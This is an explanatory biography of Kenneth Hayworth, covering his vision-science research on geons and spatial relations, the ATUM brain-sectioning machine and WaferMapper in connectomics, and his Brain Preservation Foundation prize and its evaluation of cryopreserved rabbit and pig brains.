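# Kenneth Hayworth: career from vision science at USC to connectomics at Janelia

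## From spacecraft gyroscopes to vision research at USC, to 2009

Kenneth Hayworth is an American neuroscientist and engineer known for building machines that help map the brain's wiring. He trained in computer science, designed gyroscopes for spacecraft, and earned a doctorate in the neuroscience of vision at the University of Southern California (USC). He then turned to cutting and imaging brain tissue, first at Harvard University and later at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia. He also co-founded the Brain Preservation Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes research into preserving whole brains.

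A synapse is the junction where one nerve cell passes signals to another. A connectome is a map of the connections between nerve cells in all or part of a brain, and connectomics is the making and study of such maps. Synapses are so small that people who map them mostly use electron microscopes, which form images with a beam of electrons instead of light. A scanning electron microscope (SEM) sweeps the beam over a surface. Ultrastructure is the fine structure of tissue, down to synapses and membranes, that is visible only at this resolution. Mind uploading, or whole brain emulation, is the proposed running of a person's mind on a computer from a detailed scan of the brain. Nobody has done it, but Hayworth publicly advocates it, as the biography on the Brain Preservation Foundation's page *Kenneth Hayworth* shows.

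His first degree was in computer science, from the University of California at Los Angeles (UCLA). His first job after that was at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, where he designed gyroscopes, which help a spacecraft keep track of which way it is pointing. In a magazine profile, *The Strange Neuroscience of Immortality*, Goldstein (2012) reports that Hayworth has about a dozen patents, most from his NASA years. Hayworth couldn't recall the exact number and said he had made no money from them.

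He left for graduate school at USC in 2003 with a design for an automated brain slicer that he had thought of at the laboratory. He showed it to the faculty, but nobody wanted to take it on. So he joined the lab of Irving Biederman, who studied how people recognise objects. There he scanned volunteers' brains while they looked at pictures, and at night and on weekends he built a prototype of the slicer in his garage. He received his PhD in 2009. Biederman told Goldstein that Hayworth had done "the equivalent of two dissertations in two different fields."

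### Geons and stored views

People recognise a chair even though its image on the eye changes with the viewing angle, and even when it is half hidden behind leaves or reduced to a line drawing. Biederman (1987) explained this with a theory of recognition by components. In his theory, people break an object into a few simple volumes, such as bricks, cones and cylinders, which he called geons, and recognise the object by which geons it has and how they fit together. The arrangement matters as much as the geons, since moving a mug's curved handle from the side of the cylinder to over the top makes it a pail.

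Geons are useful for this because some properties of their edges usually stay the same when the viewpoint changes. Straight edges look straight and curved edges look curved from almost any angle. Biederman and Bar (1999) argued that a difference between two objects in just one such property of one part can be enough to reduce or remove the difficulty that rotation usually adds to recognizing them. In *Recognizing Depth-Rotated Objects*, Biederman (2001) calls the full set of parts and relations a geon structural description.

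The rival view-based theories do without the parts list and hold that the brain stores an object as several flat views. It matches each new image against them, interpolating when the image falls between two. Most view-based theories imply that recognition gets slower the further an object turns from a stored view, while structural descriptions imply that the angle shouldn't affect speed as long as enough parts are visible. The textbook *Sensation & Perception, 4e*, from Sinauer, points out that cars and chairs make a poor test because everyone has already seen them from all sides. According to Peissig and Tarr (2007), structural descriptions led the debate in the 1980s, and evidence for stored views challenged them in the 1990s.

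Hayworth's contribution was to test this argument with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a stand-in for nerve cell activity. The relevant region was the lateral occipital complex (LOC), towards the back and side of the brain, which responds more strongly to pictures of intact objects than to scrambled versions of them. People probably need the LOC to see shape. *The Lateral Occipital Complex shows no net response to object familiarity* (Margalit, Shah and colleagues, 2016) cites a patient, DF, who lost the region on both sides to carbon monoxide poisoning. DF could no longer recognise objects by shape but still perceived colour and surface texture normally.

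Each point in an fMRI image combines signals from many cells, so the size of a response reveals little about what those cells are selective for. Researchers can get around this by using adaptation, the usual drop in response when someone sees the same picture a second time. They change something about the picture between the two showings. If the response still drops, the region is apparently insensitive to the change. If the response recovers, which researchers call a release from adaptation, the region apparently encodes whatever changed.

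This standard reading has a known problem. Axelrod and Yovel, who describe the method for faces, cite a dissenting 2006 paper by Sawamura, Orban and Vogels, who recorded from single cells in monkeys. They found that two different pictures that excited a cell equally still produced less adaptation than one picture shown twice. A release from adaptation can therefore make cells look more selective than they are.

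### Parts or lines

Adaptation, the effect of repetition, shrinks as an object rotates, which had seemed to be evidence that objects are stored as views. But as Thoma and Henson note in *Object representations in ventral and dorsal visual streams* (2011), a slightly rotated picture still shares many of its lines with the original, so the effect might shrink only because the pictures overlap less. Hayworth and Biederman removed this overlap in a 2006 study in Vision Research.

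They split the contour of line drawings of familiar objects into two complementary halves, which together made up the complete drawing with no line in both. One method deleted whole parts, leaving half of the object's parts intact in one picture and the rest in its complement. The other kept every part in both pictures but deleted alternate lines and corners from each.

According to a summary by Margalit and colleagues, who worked in the same lab, adaptation in LOC persisted fully when the second picture showed the same parts drawn with entirely different lines, and disappeared when the parts were different.

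The result rules out two obvious alternatives. Both kinds of switch replace every line on the screen, so if LOC encoded lines and corners, both should have released it from adaptation. Both also preserve the object's identity, since either half of a piano is still a piano. If LOC encoded the concept, it should therefore have stayed adapted both times. The conditions differ in which parts a viewer can make out.

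The finding also matched earlier behavioural results. In 1991 Biederman and Eric Cooper had asked people to name briefly flashed pictures of these kinds in two rounds. In the second round, people named a complement with the same parts but different lines as quickly and accurately as a picture they had already seen. The first round helped them no more with a complement that had different parts than with a differently shaped object of the same name, such as an upright piano after a grand.

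Other studies suggest that the brain retains more than an object's parts. In 2007, Haline Schendan and Marta Kutas found that swapping local lines affected a later brain wave but not an early one. Thoma and Henson analysed scans from 17 volunteers, using whole pictures and pictures cut down the middle with the halves exchanged, which disrupts the view but preserves the parts. In a region on the left underside of the brain, attended pictures of both kinds reduced the response to a later intact picture of the same object. In a region of the right parietal lobe, near the top of the brain, only whole pictures changed the response, increasing it whether or not they were attended. Thoma and Henson favour a hybrid theory in which the brain represents both parts and whole views. This seems sensible, and it is consistent with the 2006 finding as a claim about LOC.

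### Above and below

Hayworth's doctorate addressed the part of Biederman's theory that concerns how an object's parts fit together. Neurotree's entry *Kenneth J. Hayworth, Ph.D* gives the dissertation's title as *Explicit encoding of spatial relations in the human visual system: Evidence from functional neuroimaging* and lists Biederman as adviser. As the title indicates, the dissertation claims that some activity in the visual system explicitly represents relations such as "above" or "beside".

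It isn't obvious that any such thing should exist. Cells late in the visual pathway tend to respond to a particular feature more or less wherever it appears. This helps in recognising an elephant anywhere in a scene, but not in working out whether the elephant is on top of the bus or underneath it, because a "bag of features" has the same contents either way.

*Neural encoding of relative position* (Hayworth, Lescroart and Biederman, 2011) reports four adaptation experiments using minimal scenes of two objects. Sometimes the second scene reversed the relation, so that an elephant above a bus became a bus above an elephant. Swapping two objects also moves them, so a region sensitive only to movement would respond too. The experiments therefore compared the swaps with physically equivalent translations, which moved the scene without rearranging it. In the front part of LOC, the change of relation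 produced the larger release from adaptation.

The control deals with displacement well enough, but it leaves open whether the brain encodes the relation "explicitly". An elephant on a bus has a different overall outline from a bus on an elephant, so cells tuned to the outline of the pair would also recover after a swap and respond fairly weakly after a shift. A region that responds more strongly whenever a change catches the viewer's attention might do the same. Adaptation shows that a difference registered, but it can't show that the brain holds "above" as a separate item, reusable for cups and tables, as a structural description requires.

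Margalit and colleagues later built novel objects by rearranging the geons of 72 familiar ones and showed both kinds to 13 students. LOC's average response was practically the same for both kinds, but in 11 of the 13 students, its finer patterns of activity were more alike within a kind than between kinds. So LOC is sensitive to more than which parts an object has. The experiment didn't separate the effects of arrangement and familiarity, and symmetry may also have contributed, since far more of the familiar objects were symmetrical.

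A brain region can have a distinct pattern of activity for every location (discriminative information) without containing any information about which location is to the left of another (relative information). The 2016 study *Functional MRI Representational Similarity Analysis Reveals a Dissociation* found that the two are separate in the human visual system. This matters for Hayworth's claim because much of the evidence that visual areas represent location comes from computer programs that distinguish locations using brain scans, which relies on discriminative information. The 2011 experiments are among the few earlier ones aimed at relative information. Ackerman and Courtney (2012), in *Spatial relations and spatial locations are dissociated within prefrontal and parietal cortex*, found a related split elsewhere in the brain, between remembering where items were and remembering their positions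 relative to each other. LOC may not be the only region that represents spatial relations, or the main one.

The newest evidence is from monkeys. Yakubovskaya, Ramezanpour and colleagues (2026), in *The macaque IT cortex but not current artificial vision networks encode object position*, recorded from inferior temporal (IT) cortex, which researchers often treat as the monkey counterpart of LOC. They used an illusion in which people who have watched stripes drift to the right for a while see a stationary object slightly to the left of where it is. The 22 human volunteers misplaced the object by 0.20 degrees on average, and by 0.13 degrees to the right after leftward drift. Although the image on the eye hadn't moved, the position that the researchers read out from the monkeys' IT cells shifted in the same direction as the human reports. Standard artificial vision networks showed no such shift.

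This supports the general idea that the object-recognition pathway does more than identify objects, and it makes position signals there harder to dismiss as merely carried over from the eye. But the volunteers and monkeys were locating one object at a time, so the findings don't bear directly on elephants and buses. The specific claim of Hayworth's dissertation still rests mostly on evidence from adaptation.

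### Which colour goes with which shape

The binding problem is the question of how brain cells could keep two objects apart and also relate them. Hayworth (2012) published a theoretical answer, *Dynamically Partitionable Autoassociative Networks as a Solution to the Neural Binding Problem*, after he had moved to Janelia.

Hayworth's toy version uses five cells to represent colour and seven to represent shape, with 1 for an active cell and 0 for a silent one. Red is 10001 and blue is 01100; square is 0000101 and circle is 1100000. These patterns can represent one object at a time. When a red square appears beside a blue circle, the patterns combine into 11101 for colour, which matches neither red nor blue, and 1100101 for shape, which matches neither square nor circle. A blue square beside a red circle produces exactly the same combined patterns.

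A programmer could easily fix this by giving each object its own set of cells. Hayworth's dissertation had explored such a model, Multiple Slots Multiple Spotlights, in which two separate beams of attention each feed their own colour and shape cells, and he counts the 2011 experiments as some evidence for it. Most theorists reject the approach, for a reason Hayworth accepts up to a point. In a computer, a wire connects each bit of one memory register to the matching bit of the next. Nothing lines up the cells this way as a brain grows, so the pattern for red in the first set would not resemble the pattern for red in the second. A child who learned to say "red" using the first set would be unable to name a red object represented in the second.

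The popular solution relied on timing, with one set of cells alternating rapidly between the two objects, red with square and then blue with circle. Hayworth disagreed with his adviser, Biederman, who had proposed a version of this with John Hummel in 1992. Hayworth objects that theorists have found it much harder to explain how a brain could store and manipulate flickering patterns than steady ones.

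His alternative starts from an autoassociative network, a kind of memory. Training sets its connection strengths so that certain patterns of activity across the whole network are stable, and the network tends to complete any of these patterns from a fragment. Hayworth divides the network into slots. The symbol for red is one stable state of the entire network, and each slot holds only its own piece of that state. The pieces can look completely different, but they all mean red because they belong to the same state.

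During learning, every connection is switched on. Both spotlights settle on one red object while a teacher supplies the word, and the network enters a stable state that has no meaning yet. The colour cells and the speech system each learn to link their own code for red to the piece of that state in their slot. The connections between slots then switch off, so the slots can hold different symbols. For the red square and the blue circle, slots 1 and 2 hold the pieces for red and square, and slots 3 and 4 hold the pieces for blue and circle, which keeps the two objects' features separate.

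To say the first object's colour aloud, the brain would clear the speech slot and briefly switch on the connections running to it from slot 1. The red piece in slot 1 then pulls the speech slot into its own piece of the red state, which the speech system already knows how to pronounce. Comparing two slots uses a quantity called energy:

E = −Σ wᵢⱼ xᵢ xⱼ

Here x is the activity of a cell, w is the strength of the connection between two cells, and the sum covers connections in both directions between the two slots. The energy is low when the two slots hold pieces of the same state. A detector cell that fires when the energy is below some threshold would therefore signal "same colour" for any colour the network had learned, without identifying the colour. It would not fire for the red square and the blue circle.

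Hayworth tested this in software. The first simulation had five slots of 100 cells each and a scene with a red square and a red circle. The detector for matching colours was active from the start, and the symbol for red copied correctly into the speech slot. A second simulation derived from "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves Sam" that John is jealous of Sam. A third, with seven slots, used a small program from ACT-R, a psychological model of thinking, to count from two to seven.

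These runs show that the scheme is coherent and does what Hayworth designed it to do, but not that brains use it. He also simplified in places, starting the first simulation with the scene already in the slots and having the counting program fetch its number facts from an ordinary look-up table. The theory also needs two kinds of cell, which he offers as predictions about the brain's wiring but doesn't test with any experiment on a brain in the paper. One kind switches whole blocks of connections on and off, a job he tentatively gives to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. The other approximates the energy sum, and he concedes that how such cells could learn to do so in a living brain "remains to be explored".

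## The automated brain slicer and the Harvard years, 2003–2012

Electrons hardly penetrate tissue, so researchers have to cut a piece of brain into sections a few tens of nanometres thick to see inside it with an electron microscope. Machines called ultramicrotomes could do this decades before Hayworth took an interest. A technician hardens the tissue in plastic resin, the machine moves the block past a diamond knife, and each section floats onto the water in a small trough behind the blade.

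Collecting the sections was the hard part. The technician picked them up by hand, a few at a time, and laid them on slotted grids covered with a plastic film only nanometres thick. The film had to be that thin because the usual instrument, a transmission electron microscope (TEM), forms its image from electrons that pass through the specimen. Anyone tracing a nerve fibre has to find it again in each successive section. According to Hall, Hartwieg and Nguyen, in *Automated Serial Sections to Tape*, one bent grid or broken film could therefore end a whole reconstruction.

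In 1986, after about a dozen years of work, researchers finished mapping the nervous system of *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons. In his first patent on the slicer, Hayworth wrote that a mouse brain was 100,000 times the size of the worm and a human brain 100 million times.

### The garage prototype

Hayworth spent six months and about $10,000 of his own money on the garage prototype, which was crude but worked. Biederman called it "the apple peeler". Hayworth put photographs of it on a website and emailed John Fiala, a neuroscientist at Boston University who had called for new ways to image entire brains in a 2002 paper. Fiala sent the link to Jeff Lichtman, a Harvard biologist, who phoned Hayworth and flew him out to give a talk.

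Fiala, who was there, told Goldstein that the ideas "met with skepticism and even derision." Lichtman then flew Hayworth out a second time to meet a group of electron microscope specialists. Hayworth had read the papers but had never used an electron microscope, and he found the meeting intimidating. By his account, Lichtman still had doubts afterwards but agreed to apply with him for a grant. In 2005 the McKnight Endowment Fund for Neuroscience gave them $200,000 to develop the prototype.

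More money followed, and Hayworth divided his time between Los Angeles and Boston until he finished his PhD in 2009. He then joined Lichtman's lab full time as a postdoctoral fellow and stayed until April 2012, although Harvard distanced itself from his views on mind uploading.

The experts had some reason to doubt Hayworth's original design, since the machine that eventually spread to other labs lacked most of its distinctive features.

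### From a lathe to a strip of tape

Hayworth had filed for a patent in July 2004, with Amy Au Hayworth as co-inventor. The patent office granted it in 2010, and Harvard owns it. *Methods and apparatuses for the automated production, collection, handling, and imaging* (Hayworth and Hayworth, 2010) describes a main design in which 27 cubes of tissue, each a millimetre across, sit around the rim of a resin cylinder on a jeweller's lathe. The cylinder turns while a knife advances into it at constant speed, peeling off one long ribbon. Each turn adds a slice of every cube to the ribbon. The inventors expected this continuous motion to be steadier than that of an ordinary ultramicrotome, in which the knife meets and leaves the block at every section. Steadiness matters over thousands of sections.

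A roller would stick tape to the face of the block just before the knife reached it, to support the fragile ribbon as it came off. A second layer of tape would protect the other side. Since a TEM can't image tissue through tape, a punch had to cut a window over each piece of tissue, in time with the turning cylinder. The finished reel would go into a sealed cassette on the side of the microscope, and motors would wind any chosen section into the beam, like a frame of film in a projector. The tape doubled back on itself inside the microscope, so the cylinder had three extra positions without tissue to provide holes for the beam to pass through.

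The grant was for a machine of this kind. The McKnight Foundation's *Awardees* lists the project as an "Automatic Tape-collecting Lathe-Ultramicrotome", or ATLUM, which would prepare sections for a TEM. The first conference report, by Kasthuri, Lichtman, Hayworth and Richard Schalek, also had TEM in its title, *Automating the collection of ultrathin serial sections for large volume TEM reconstructions* (2006).

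The team later switched to the SEM, which forms its image from electrons that come back off the surface. By then the best SEMs could produce sharp images of a thin section. Because the beam no longer had to pass through the tape, the tape could be solid and sturdy, and the team no longer needed windows, the punch that cut them or the projector-style cassette. However, each section now needed a path for electric charge to flow away, either through a conductive tape or through a thin carbon coating.

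ATLUM was large, and the original cost about $200,000 to build. Its successor, ATUM, dropped the lathe. It uses a commercial ultramicrotome to cut the sections and adds only the part that collects them. Hall and colleagues describe ATUM as much more practical for ordinary laboratories.

ATUM collects sections on a conveyor belt of plastic tape that dips into the water behind the knife. The 2004 patent application included a similar belt among its alternatives, but the inventors considered it simpler and less reliable, because the tissue floats unsupported for a moment. Harvard received a later patent from the same family in 2018. *Methods, apparatus and systems for production, collection, handling, and imaging* (Hayworth and Hayworth, 2018) covers a water bath, a conductive tape, a conveyor and a take-up reel, which together are essentially ATUM.

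Each new section pushes the one before it onto the moving tape, which lifts it out of the water and carries it to the reel. A computer monitors the water level through a camera and tops it up from a syringe, so the operator can leave the room. After about 100 micrometres of tissue, or some 3,300 sections at 30 nanometres, the ultramicrotome reaches the end of its travel and somebody has to reset it. The researchers then cut the tape into strips and stick them to silicon wafers 10 centimetres across. Hayworth, Morgan and colleagues (2014), in *Imaging ATUM ultrathin section libraries with WaferMapper*, show one run of over 3,000 sections that took up more than 15 metres of tape and 20 wafers. They could tolerate one or two damaged sections in a hundred, as long as these weren't next to each other.

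### Who did what

Reviewers differ on who should get credit for the tape collector. *Q&A: Array tomography* (2018) credits "Hayworth and colleagues", while *Neurons on tape* (Kislinger, Niemann and colleagues, 2023) credits Lichtman's laboratory. Both are fair, since Hayworth brought the idea and built the machines, while Lichtman ran the lab and kept pressing him to cut thinner. Lichtman compared him to Scotty, the *Star Trek* engineer who is constantly asked for more power.

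Schalek worked on the collector from the first report onwards and was still publishing on the method more than a decade after Hayworth left. Narayanan Kasthuri led the reconstruction of mouse cortex described below. A widely used method of soaking tissue in heavy metals before embedding it in resin is named after Juan Carlos Tapia. The metals give an SEM the contrast it needs to image quickly. Sebastian Seung's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) worked on the computing.

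Ten people from these groups co-wrote the report on ATUM, *Development of High-Throughput, High-Resolution 3D Reconstruction of Large-Volume Biological Tissue* (Schalek, Kasthuri and colleagues, 2011). They had cut 2,100 sections of mouse cortex, each 29 nanometres thick, and imaged them at several resolutions. The finest images, at 3 nanometres per pixel, covered a square 48 micrometres on a side. They had traced every object in a cube only 5 micrometres on a side.

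### Why imaging became the bottleneck

A cubic millimetre of brain shows how far the cutting had run ahead of everything else. At 30 nanometres per section:

1 mm ÷ 30 nm ≈ 33,000 sections

At 1,000 sections a day, the rate that Hall and colleagues give for an unattended machine, the cutting takes 33 days. Now suppose that the microscope records one pixel for every 4 × 4 nanometres, which is fine enough to follow thin nerve fibres and see synapses. Each section is then 250,000 pixels wide and 250,000 high:

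250,000 × 250,000 ≈ 6 × 10¹⁰ pixels per section

6 × 10¹⁰ × 33,000 ≈ 2 × 10¹⁵ voxels

A voxel is a pixel with depth, and each one here measures 4 × 4 × 30 nanometres. At one byte per voxel, the images fill about two petabytes, or two million gigabytes.

Hayworth and colleagues give 10 million pixels a second as a standard imaging rate. At that speed, one section takes about an hour and three quarters to scan, while the ultramicrotome cuts a new one every minute and a half. A single microscope would need more than six years of continuous scanning to image the sections cut in a month, not counting time spent moving and focusing.

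Lichtman had already described the problem in a newspaper report from about 2010, NDTV's *Mapping the brain slice by slice*: "The cutting is easy. The big time sink is imaging." His lab was then cutting 7,000 sections in three days. Schalek and colleagues sped up the scanning to 25 billionths of a second per pixel, four times the standard rate, but imaging the cubic millimetre would still take about 20 months. They estimated that a whole mouse brain had roughly a thousand times that volume, and expected it to take many years even with many microscopes running in parallel.

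### Imaging only what matters

WaferMapper, software that Hayworth and colleagues published in 2014 after he moved to Janelia, deals with this by imaging less. The wafers serve as a library of tissue that researchers can come back to.

The software first takes a picture of each whole wafer and finds the sections by sliding a sample image of one section across the picture. This typically locates more than 95 per cent of them, and the user adds the rest with a few clicks. The microscope then takes a coarse overview of every section, usually at about a micrometre per pixel, and the software aligns the overviews into a three-dimensional map. For the cubic millimetre above, the map would be about 33 gigabytes, roughly 1/60,000 the size of the full set of images.

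The user browses the map and marks a region of interest. The microscope then returns to that region in every section, rotates the image to the right orientation, focuses and records the region at high resolution. Reference marks at the edges of each wafer let the software recover the wafer's coordinates whenever somebody reloads it. Automatic focusing failed about 5 per cent of the time on the microscopes the team used, so WaferMapper also checks the images and retakes bad ones.

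The paper gives the example of a slab of mouse brain measuring 0.5 × 2.5 × 3 millimetres, which contains part of the thalamus, part of the visual cortex and the fibres between them. ATUM could cut it into 17,000 sections in a few days. Imaging all of it at 5 nanometres per pixel would produce 5 petabytes of data and take one microscope over 15 years. But the connected parts of the two regions are a tiny fraction of the slab, and imaging only those parts could reduce the time by a factor of ten or more.

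This works because ATUM keeps the tissue. Methods that image the face of a block and then shave it away can image each layer only once, whereas the Harvard group reimaged some wafers after years on a bench. Several microscopes can also share the wafers from one run. The saving depends on knowing what to look for, though. A map of every connection in a cubic millimetre, the kind Hayworth would need for mind uploading, still requires scanning the whole volume. For such scans, the lab turned to faster hardware, including an SEM that scans with many beams at once.

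### Mouse and human cortex

The best-known result from Hayworth's time in the lab is *Saturated Reconstruction of a Volume of Neocortex*, which Kasthuri and colleagues, including Hayworth, published in *Cell* in 2015. According to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *BRAIN Investigators Produce Automated Technique Allowing High Resolution Reconstruction of Mouse Cortex*, the work took six years and covered 0.13 cubic millimetres of the part of the cortex that handles touch. Within a small part of that tissue, the team traced every nerve fibre and supporting cell, and catalogued the synapses down to the packets of chemical signal inside them.

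They used the catalogue to test the assumption that nerve cells whose branches come close together probably connect. If this were true, researchers could predict much of a connectome from cell shapes alone, without having to see each synapse. But closeness was not enough to predict which excitatory fibres formed synapses with which neighbours. This was a small piece of one mouse's cortex, but the result is still a good argument for imaging at a resolution high enough to show each synapse, even though that makes the work very slow.

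The largest dataset came after Hayworth had left. Schalek, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Volume Electron Microscopy Workflows for the study of Large-Scale Neural Connectomics*, list a cubic millimetre of human cortex that takes up more than 1.3 petabytes, close to the size calculated above. Surgeons had removed the tissue to reach the source of a patient's epilepsy. In *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (2024), Alexander Shapson-Coe and colleagues counted about 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses in it. Most connections onto a given neuron were weak, but in rare cases a single incoming fibre made as many as 50 synapses with it. The Lichtman Lab lists a 2024 Good Tech Award from the New York Times for the reconstruction.

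By 2023 the lab's longest series had reached 33,000 sections, enough for the cubic millimetre in the example, and the lab was making about one error per 500 sections. The sections can still wrinkle on the tape or pick up dust and scratches, and aligning thousands of separate images is complicated.

### Selling the machine

Hayworth and Schalek started a company, Synaptoscopics, to get the collector into other labs. By mid-2012, Columbia, MIT, Harvard Medical School and the Albert Einstein College of Medicine had the devices. The two had also been to Vienna by then to meet engineers from the microscope maker Leica, which was interested in selling the collector.

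The product that reached the market came from a different firm. RMC Products, part of Boeckeler Instruments, launched the ATUMtome with the microscope maker Zeiss in November 2014 (Thomas, 2014, *RMC Products Launches ATUMtome to Automate Serial Sectioning for 3-D Imaging Applications*). It was made under licence from Harvard and went first to early adopters. In 2023 Kislinger and colleagues described it as the only commercial machine based on the Lichtman lab's prototype.

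They also found that few people used the method. A simple PubMed search for papers since 2005 returned 65 hits for ATUM, 418 for the method that shaves the block with a knife inside the microscope, and 677 for FIB-SEM, the ion-beam method that Hayworth took up at Janelia. These counts are rough, because a paper can use a technique without naming it in the text that the search covers. Kislinger and colleagues suggest that the competing methods seem more approachable because companies sell them as complete systems and users consider them more robust.

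Researchers still use ATUM when they need large areas of tissue or want to return to the same sections. Kislinger and colleagues use it to search for rare disease damage in brain tissue, and others have used it to study ovaries and kidneys. Some groups build their own collectors. *Connectomics of the Octopus vulgaris vertical lobe* (2023) used a home-made one and WaferMapper to map part of an octopus's memory centre from 892 sections. In late 2024, *Nonvesicular lipid transfer drives myelin growth in the central nervous system*, a study of the insulation around nerve fibres, used the commercial machine with tape donated by Lichtman and Schalek.

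## Founding the Brain Preservation Foundation and running its prize, 2010–2018

Hayworth started the Brain Preservation Foundation while still working on the slicer at Harvard. The futurist John Smart is usually named as his co-founder. In an announcement excerpted in Fight Aging!'s *The Brain Preservation Technology Prize*, Hayworth also mentions a third colleague, Jacob DiMare. The usual founding date is 27 August 2010, but the foundation had already published its prize rules that June. Its own history, in the Brain Preservation Foundation's *Newly invented Aldehyde-Stabilized Cryopreservation procedure wins Brain Preservation Prize* (2016), goes back to May 2009.

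The foundation aimed to promote research and to keep any resulting preservation method legal. When Goldstein profiled Hayworth in 2012, it had a handful of volunteers and a sticker on Hayworth's mailbox, but no office, operating budget or endowment. Hayworth had first tried to persuade Peter Diamandis, founder of the X Prize Foundation, to run a brain preservation prize, but came away thinking the subject was "too hot" for Diamandis's corporate sponsors.

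Nearly all the prize money came from one anonymous pledge of $100,000. The foundation later named the donor as the entrepreneur Saar Wilf. Checking the entries cost extra, around $8,000 a brain according to the fundraising appeal *Help the Brain Preservation Foundation*. The appeal asked readers to vote for the foundation in a contest for about $50,000 from the musician Steve Aoki.

### Why preserve a brain

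In *Killed by Bad Philosophy* (2010), Hayworth bases his argument on an operation sometimes used to treat dangerous aneurysms, in which surgeons cool the patient's brain to about 10 °C and stop the blood flow for up to an hour. Nerve cells stop signalling to each other at that temperature, yet patients wake up as themselves, with their memories. Hayworth concludes that memory and personality must be stored in structure that survives when brain activity stops, and he thinks this is mostly the pattern of synapses. If so, preserving that structure might preserve the person, at least as information, until somebody can scan the brain and run it on a computer.

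Hayworth also argued in a 2012 paper in the International Journal of Machine Consciousness, quoted by Goldstein, that mind uploading is an "enormous engineering challenge" that doesn't require "radically new science and technologies."

The operation is good evidence that memories survive a halt in brain activity. But it doesn't show that synapses in particular store them, because cooling leaves the brain's proteins and everything else in place as well. It also doesn't show that a copy would be the same person, since the patient wakes up with the original brain.

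Hayworth distinguishes a person's moment-to-moment awareness from their lasting store of memories, skills and habits, and identifies the person with the store. On this view, a computer with your memories would be you, and so would a second computer running beside it. Hayworth thinks people resist this because natural selection has given them a useful illusion of a unique inner self. Susan Blackmore, one of the foundation's advisers, questioned this view in the Guardian in March 2018, asking how a preserved brain could ever be "you". The Brain Preservation Foundation (2018) published two replies within days.

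Hayworth also believes that people should have the legal right to choose preservation before natural death.

### The rules

Cryonics companies had been storing people at very low temperatures for decades without showing that the brain's wiring survived. Hayworth had been a sceptical member of one of them, Alcor, since the mid-1990s. He wrote in *Ken Hayworth's personal response to MIT Technology Review article* (2015) that he had started the prize as a challenge to Alcor and others like it.

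The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Rules for the Brain Preservation Technology Prize* (2010) required winners to preserve a whole brain for more than 100 years, with every synapse intact and every nerve fibre traceable to its connections in electron microscope images. A quarter of the purse was for preserving the brain of a mouse or another small mammal. The rest was for preserving the brain of a large mammal, such as a pig, by a method that would suit a hospital and might eventually cost less than $20,000. Winners also had to publish their method in a peer-reviewed journal.

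One microscope would have needed years to image even a cubic millimetre, so nobody could check every synapse. The rules instead had examiners cut through the brain at one-millimetre intervals and image every exposed face, 5 to 10 for a mouse and 30 to 50 for a pig, to look for damage anywhere in the brain. Examiners would also take at least three small blocks, each at least 10 micrometres on a side, and image them in three dimensions to see whether the fibres could be traced.

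The team had to succeed with two brains, and a representative of the foundation had to watch the second attempt. The foundation expected a winner within five years.

### The contest

By 2012 the prize had two serious contestants. One was 21st Century Medicine, a California cryobiology company that filled brains with antifreeze chemicals and cooled them until they turned solid without forming ice. But the chemicals also drew out water and shrank the brains to half their size, squashing the fibres so badly that nobody could trace them.

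Shawn Mikula, a researcher at the Max Planck Society in Germany, embedded mouse brains in plastic, much as electron microscopists do with small samples. The usual chemicals preserve and stain tissue well only a few hundred micrometres deep. Mikula found that adding formamide let them work through a whole mouse brain. In May 2015 the foundation announced that he would win the first stage if its own imaging confirmed his results, according to Fight Aging!'s *Brain Preservation Foundation Prize Update* (2015).

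By then 21st Century Medicine had changed its approach. A new lead researcher, recently out of MIT, was working on aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation (ASC), which fixes the brain chemically before cold storage. The fixative, glutaraldehyde, locks proteins in place and stops decay, which allows time to add antifreeze without shrinking the brain. The brain is then stored at −135 °C. Popular Science's *Researchers Have Preserved An Entire Rabbit Brain* notes that the engineer Eric Drexler had suggested the idea in a 1986 book. Apparently nobody had seriously tried it on a whole brain.

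Fixation can't be undone, so a brain preserved with ASC will never work as living tissue again. The method therefore makes sense as a route to revival only for people who believe in mind uploading, and Hayworth called it "cryonics for uploaders."

Both teams submitted brains in September 2015. Hayworth found damage in the core of Mikula's mouse brain and disqualified it, although the foundation said it had come extremely close.

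### The evidence for the two awards

The rabbit brain from 21st Century Medicine won the $26,735 small-mammal prize in February 2016. Hayworth had watched the whole procedure with Michael Shermer, the founding publisher of *Skeptic* magazine and an adviser to the foundation. Hayworth spent four months on the evaluation and imaged hundreds of regions in two dimensions. For the Brain Preservation Foundation's *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Rabbit Brain Evaluation Images*, he also imaged three volumes by FIB-SEM, two from the cortex and one from the striatum, a structure deeper in the brain. The circuits looked the same as those in control brains that had been fixed but not stored cold.

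A pig brain won the $80,000 large-mammal prize in March 2018. Before the award, Hayworth watched the brain come out of storage as a solid and warm up. He looked for ice damage as the team cut it into pieces and saw none. He then chose one spot more or less at random in each of four thin slices and imaged those spots by FIB-SEM.

In the Brain Preservation Foundation's *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Pig Brain Evaluation Images*, the synapses look as well preserved as those in other fixed tissue used in connectomics, and the fibres appear traceable. The main flaw was abnormal clumps of fat molecules inside cells, which didn't seem to interfere with tracing. Several other regions gave similar results.

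This is strong evidence about the places Hayworth looked at, but the published pig images fall well short of the survey described in the rules. They do not include the 30 to 50 complete faces it called for. Even at the coarser of two resolutions, the four posted volumes total less than a ten-thousandth of a cubic millimetre. The finer files have a resolution of 16 nanometres, and the rules called for better than 10, although the winning researcher recalls that Hayworth scanned at both 8 and 16. The foundation describes the posted images as a subset of what it took, and it had reserved the right to change the protocol. Still, the claim that ASC preserved every connection in the pig's brain is an extrapolation. It is reasonable if the chemicals reached everywhere, but a sparse sample could overlook a small patch that they missed.

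The hospital requirement also seems to have loosened. The rules called for a procedure "virtually identical" to one a hospital might use on a person. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *A technology designed to preserve synapses across the whole brain* (2018) describes the winning entry as a "laboratory demonstration" that doesn't settle how to control quality in human patients.

### Who judged the entries

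In *Proposal for a Brain Preservation Technology Prize*, Hayworth originally suggested inviting independent scientists and doctors to set the criteria and make the final decision. The published rules gave that decision to the foundation instead. According to Prisco (2016), in *The Small Mammal Brain Preservation Prize Has Been Won*, the two official judges in 2016 were Hayworth and Sebastian Seung, a connectomics researcher who had worked with the Harvard group and since moved to Princeton. Seung also sat on the foundation's advisory board.

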